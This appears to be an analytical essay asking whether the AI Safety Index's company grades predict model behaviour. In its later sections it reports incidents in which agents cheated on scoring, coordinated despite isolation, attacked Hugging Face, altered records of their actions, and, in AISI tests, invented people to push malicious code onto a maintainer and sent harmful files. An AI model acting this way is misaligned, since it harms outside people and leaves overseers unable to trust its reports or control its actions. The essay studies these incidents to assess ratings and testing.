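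The grades can also change when the leaders' views haven't. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave the company a D+ for Risk Assessment that December, and the company's grade fell to F seven months later. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ over the same period. The companies had released new models and the panel had a new member, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from worse testing.

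### Why the overall grade would mislead

The overall grades are partly based on leaders' statements, so comparing the two would not be an independent test. Two of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain are whether leaders publicly acknowledge and warn about catastrophic risks, and whether the company has endorsed the statement on superintelligence.

If reviewers weighted every indicator in that domain equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score. Going from F to A on both would add only about 0.13 points. But the Institute let reviewers choose their own weights and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't subtract these indicators' effect from the score.

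Companies also get credit for words in other domains. The Safety Frameworks domain covers published policies, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received some credit there for signing voluntary commitments, even though neither had published a framework. The reviewers also had the leaders' statements when they graded the other domains. A good impression of Amodei's essays could have made them slightly more generous about Anthropic's testing, so even the Risk Assessment grades may not be completely independent of what leaders say.

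### What the index can't measure

A good Risk Assessment grade means that a company looked for dangers, not that its model is safe. Meta found in testing that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. Finding and publishing this is good practice. A company with a weaker model and no tests would get a worse grade, even if its model could do less harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

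The Current Harms domain comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it includes each model's results on public safety benchmarks. Across the nine companies, its grades correlate with the Risk Assessment grades at about 0.60. With so few companies, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 9% of the time even if the two were unrelated. There are also clear exceptions, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got an F for Risk Assessment but a C- for Current Harms, while Meta got a D+ for Risk Assessment and a D- for Current Harms.

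Even Current Harms covers much more than how a model behaves, including privacy, watermarking and military customers. Some reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran, although the company refuses to let customers use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. If the report is right, the deaths are a reason to worry about whom Anthropic sells to, but they aren't evidence that Claude disobeyed anyone.

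The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the index's main weakness, that companies control most of the evidence. It can't verify their claims, and it didn't try to assess how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A company that tests carefully in private can look the same as one that doesn't test at all.

The publisher also campaigns for stricter rules. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained when the December edition came out that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", American Bazaar reported. The Institute organised the superintelligence statement that is one of the indicators. Two of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger, have founded organisations concerned with AI, and Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous".

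These views could make the panel harsh, but being harsh on every company wouldn't change the ranking much. Z.ai got an F in three domains even though its chief executive had signed the Institute's own statement, so the reviewers weren't simply rewarding allies. Bias is a more serious possibility in the policy indicator, where a company loses marks for opposing the kind of law the Institute wants.

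Another rating might rank the labs differently. Stanford's transparency index also put xAI near the bottom, but Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were only in the middle. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, Anthropic had the best grade for Information Sharing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Soon after the index came out, agents built by two of its three highest-rated companies turned out to have attacked real organisations.

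On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. From 11 to 13 July, some of them attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. It then let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 joined the attack.

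Many of the agents had been trying to cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Some agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they succeeded in places, but only on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part in the attack.

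The investigators learned much that Hugging Face couldn't have learned from its side of the attack. They read the agents' reasoning, which let them comment on the agents' motives, and they showed how much the agents had cooperated. One investigator later called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The investigators did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited how much of the agents' original reasoning the report could quote. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they raised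 questions about what they had seen.

The investigators admitted considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

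The index's reviewers had pointed out a related weakness at OpenAI. They noted that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so the risks of internal use were largely unexamined. The attack came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, so the reviewers' comments would have prepared a reader for it better than the C+ alone.

Anthropic also had incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth case.

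### The UK's tests in July

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven AI models try to break into them. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems on 28 July and found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI attributes both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Claude Mythos 5. The table gives the number of runs for each model.

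| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left messages inviting other agents to collaborate. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

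AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The public couldn't buy the models in that form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were right. AISI also couldn't be certain when an agent understood that its actions were affecting real people.

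Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent and the models equally likely to misbehave, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left. Most of the 17 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are much weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than 17 unrelated actions would be.

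The clean record of the other five models is also hard to interpret, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 20% of its runs would still have a 13% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

### Why incidents don't make the ratings worthless

Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the index, and its model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. There are several possible explanations for this besides the ratings being useless or even backwards.

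More capable models can do more damage when they misbehave. In an invented example, a strong model tries to break into an outside system in 2% of difficult tasks and succeeds half the time, while a weak one tries in 10% but succeeds only once in 50 attempts. The strong model breaks in during 1% of tasks and the weak one during 0.2%, so the strong model causes five times as many break-ins despite trying far less often. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes, which helps, but even a failed attempt can take considerable ability, such as inventing several people to deceive a software maintainer.

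Companies that cooperate with testers give them more chances to find problems. AISI could switch off the developers' filters because it was a trusted testing partner. If a company never gives anyone that access, its model can't produce an embarrassing result under those conditions. Anthropic's disclosures similarly made its record look worse than silence would have.

AISI was also testing newer models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the index's reviewers had looked at Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A company's testing habits may carry over from one model to the next, but its grade for an old model can't show that it tested the new one well.

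These explanations could easily become excuses. If people attribute every bad result at a highly rated company to honesty, and every clean record at a poorly rated one to secrecy, no evidence could count against the ratings. The incidents show that serious misbehaviour can occur at a highly rated company, but we can't tell from them whether it is more or less common at lower-rated companies, because there is no comparable record for most of them.

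### A fairer comparison

To find out whether better-rated companies build better-behaved systems, testers would need to give every company's models the same tasks under the same conditions. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan has launched a tracker that does roughly this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker covers 17 benchmarks and that Gray Swan funds its public evaluations independently and controls what it publishes.

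One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to do. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Z.ai's open model was among the worst. So far, these results fit the July grades well.

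Google doesn't fit this pattern. It had the same Risk Assessment grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on a different benchmark, which tests whether someone can take control of a model by hiding instructions in what it reads. Attackers succeeded against them only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. A single rating for Google can't predict both results, so an outsider would need to ask about the particular danger and model.

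The tracker is much better than a list of incidents for comparing companies, but it has weaknesses. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to reduce cheating, so GPT-6.2 Astra's good score may reflect that incident more than the company's earlier habits. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

A more convincing study would record each company's rating before its next model came out, then test that model without telling the company the tasks in advance. The testers would also have to compare models of similar ability, or use tasks that all of them could complete honestly. Otherwise a weak model might look well behaved only because it lacked the ability to behave worse.

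Comparing the companies' models would take many more runs than AISI had. An 80% chance of telling a model that misbehaves in 2% of runs from one that does so in 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 1,100 runs of each, or roughly 10,000 for all nine companies. Even with perfect measurements, nine companies would give only nine points to compare with the ratings. A correlation would have to be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so one edition of the index probably wouldn't be enough.

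Records from ordinary use would be a useful check on the tests. An outside evaluator could count serious incidents per million tasks at each company, using the same definition of an incident. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set common standards, so they could agree on such a definition. But DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba didn't sign, so most of the companies with the worst grades for testing would be missing from the comparison.

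The count would also have to distinguish between causes. In AISI's tests, the testers' own instructions were partly at fault, and blaming Anthropic for those would be unfair. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. If investigators kept tracing incidents at highly rated companies to careless training, outsiders would have good reason to stop relying on the ratings.
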